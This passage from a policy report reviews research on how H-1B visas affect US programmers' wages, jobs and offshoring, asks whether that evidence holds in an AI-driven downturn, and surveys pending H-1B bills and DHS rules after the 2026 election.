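Neither study can show what happens to programmers nationwide. To estimate that, Bound, Khanna and Morales built a model of the US economy in *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the United States* (2018). They fitted it to the internet boom of 1994 to 2001, partly because employers were at or near the cap for much of that time, so the law largely set the number of foreign workers. They then ran the model without the immigration.

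According to the 2017 working paper, with less immigration US computer scientists would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001, and 6.1% to 10.8% more Americans would have worked in the field. Americans as a whole would have been worse off, because immigration lowered prices and raised the output of technology goods. So critics are right that immigration hurt local programmers, even in a boom. How much it hurt them depends on the model's assumptions, and the model doesn't allow companies to move programming work abroad.

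#### Would the jobs move abroad?

Glennon (2020) matched visa records to data on US multinationals and their foreign offices in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* For every visa the government refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, and the most international companies hired 0.9. The jobs went mainly to China, India and Canada, and research jobs moved most. After the cap fell in 2004, companies that depended heavily on H-1B workers increased employment abroad 27% more than less dependent ones, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020).

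In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration, Glennon argued that limits on skilled immigration encourage firms to move jobs abroad, even if some visa holders displace Americans. But her average is consistent with the opposite view, because if 100 refusals create 40 jobs abroad, employers might give some of the other 60 jobs to local workers or leave them empty.

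Glennon's findings are compatible with those of Doran and colleagues because they concern different kinds of firms. Only 11% of the firms in the 2006 and 2007 lotteries were multinationals. A 20-person software company in Ohio with no office in Bangalore may well hire locally if it loses the lottery. Restricting visas could therefore help American programmers at small firms while leading large firms to move work abroad.

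#### Does this evidence apply to a slump caused by AI?

The lotteries took place from 2005 to 2007 and in 2020, and the companies that entered them wanted more staff. A programmer who missed out on a job in 2006 could usually find another, but one who misses out now may look for months, so each displacement does more harm than it did then.

Mahajan and colleagues followed firms through the financial crisis, until 2011, and the gains from winning the visa lottery lasted. That is some reassurance, but the crisis reduced spending on almost everything, whereas AI could reduce demand for programmers while the rest of the economy grows, and no lottery study covers such a period.

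Much depends on whether customers buy a lot more software when it gets cheaper. In earlier work, Bound and colleagues found that the number of Americans pushed out of computing depended heavily on how strongly demand for programmers responded to their pay. An extra visa holder takes work from someone else if companies need a fixed amount of code, but there may be room for both if companies order more code as it gets cheaper.

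Glennon's result probably weakens in a slump. A company that can't get a visa for an AI researcher may still hire her in Toronto, but one that no longer needs software testers won't hire them there either. On the other hand, remote work has made it easier to hire abroad since 2004, and each experienced engineer who goes home to Hyderabad adds to the workers companies can hire there.

None of these studies looked at laid-off visa holders finding new sponsors. They measured what happens when a firm gets a new worker, who is often younger and less experienced than someone with eight years in the American industry. A longer grace period or an open permit would affect laid-off visa holders, so the displacement figures are only a rough guide to what those policies would do.

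### Why tied status can hurt local workers

If a visa holder can't easily leave her job, an employer has a reason to prefer her to a local applicant who would refuse the same pay and hours. Doran and colleagues suggest that an employer's power over a worker's green card could explain why one H-1B worker seemed to replace more than one other person.

Borjas estimates that winning an H-1B visa saves a firm more than $100,000 in pay over six years. He compares the visa to a noncompete agreement, which stops an employee from joining a rival. Other research has found that these agreements cut wages by 4% to 14%. In his model, even a fee above $100,000 might hardly reduce demand for the visas, though it would raise at least $5 billion and favour better-paid workers. If firms save money partly because the visa ties workers to them, loosening that tie would directly reduce their preference for visa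 holders.

Some of the programme's critics want visa holders to have more freedom. The Economic Policy Institute has argued that temporary workers should be able to change jobs easily and apply for green cards themselves. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, wants to stop companies from underpaying foreign staff or replacing Americans with them.

Critics who mainly want fewer foreign workers rightly object that a freer visa would make more people want to come and stay. But the cap would still limit how many new workers could enter each year.

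### The bills and rules now under consideration

Every bill in this table will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Sponsors who return to the next Congress can reintroduce lapsed bills.

| Bill | Sponsor | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| EXILE Act, H.R. 7451 | Greg Steube, Republican | Sets the annual H-1B cap at zero |
| End H-1B Abuse Act | Tim Sheehy, Republican | Stops new H-1B visas for three years and writes the $100,000 fee into law |
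| SMARTER Act, H.R. 10400 | David Schweikert, Republican | Replaces the H-1B with a new status and awards employment green cards by points |
| H.R. 10643 | Beth Van Duyne, Republican | Raises the top fine for displacing US workers from $35,000 to $250,000 |
| S. 5638 | Jon Husted, Republican | Narrows an exemption for employers that depend on H-1B staff |
| S. 2928 | Chuck Grassley, Republican, and Dick Durbin, Democrat | Adds protections for US workers and federal oversight of employers |

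Sheehy's bill would also tighten eligibility and restrict foreign students, according to IANS's *US senator seeks three-year H-1B visa freeze* (2026). Steube's bill had seen no action since February. Husted's bill most directly addresses hiring local workers first. Currently, employers with a large share of H-1B staff must try to recruit Americans and must not displace them, but those rules don't apply to a visa worker who earns at least $60,000 or has a relevant master's degree. At today's salaries, that exempts almost everyone. EconoTimes' *Three Immigration Bills Put H-1B Rules in Focus Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that Husted would replace the $60,000 test with twice the national average wage, or roughly $140,000 based on the 2024 figure.

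Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats (AP, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). An early count gave them 53 Senate seats, including two independents (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check*, 2026). Husted lost his Senate seat to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat close to the trade unions, and Durbin is retiring.

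Bills to abolish the H-1B now have little chance, but the new majority isn't united behind visa holders. *H-1B visa program faces an uphill battle in the next Congress* (Mullick, 2026) lists Brown, Bernie Sanders and Ruben Gallego among the programme's critics, and says that fear of AI has made it harder to defend. Scott Colom, the Democrat who won a Republican seat in Mississippi, told a town hall on 24 November that companies had too often looked overseas to fill technology jobs. The Sentinel's *US Lawmakers Push for H-1B Visa Reforms Amid Bipartisan Debate* notes that lawmakers who criticise employers' hiring don't necessarily want to end the programme.

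Despite the election, DHS can still finish its proposals to end the grace period, charge $103,265 for petitions under the cap, put fees on OPT and stop deferring to earlier approvals. Congress can cancel a new regulation by simple majorities, but the president can veto the cancellation, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. With 258 seats and every member voting, House Democrats would need 32 Republicans, and an override would be harder still in the Senate.
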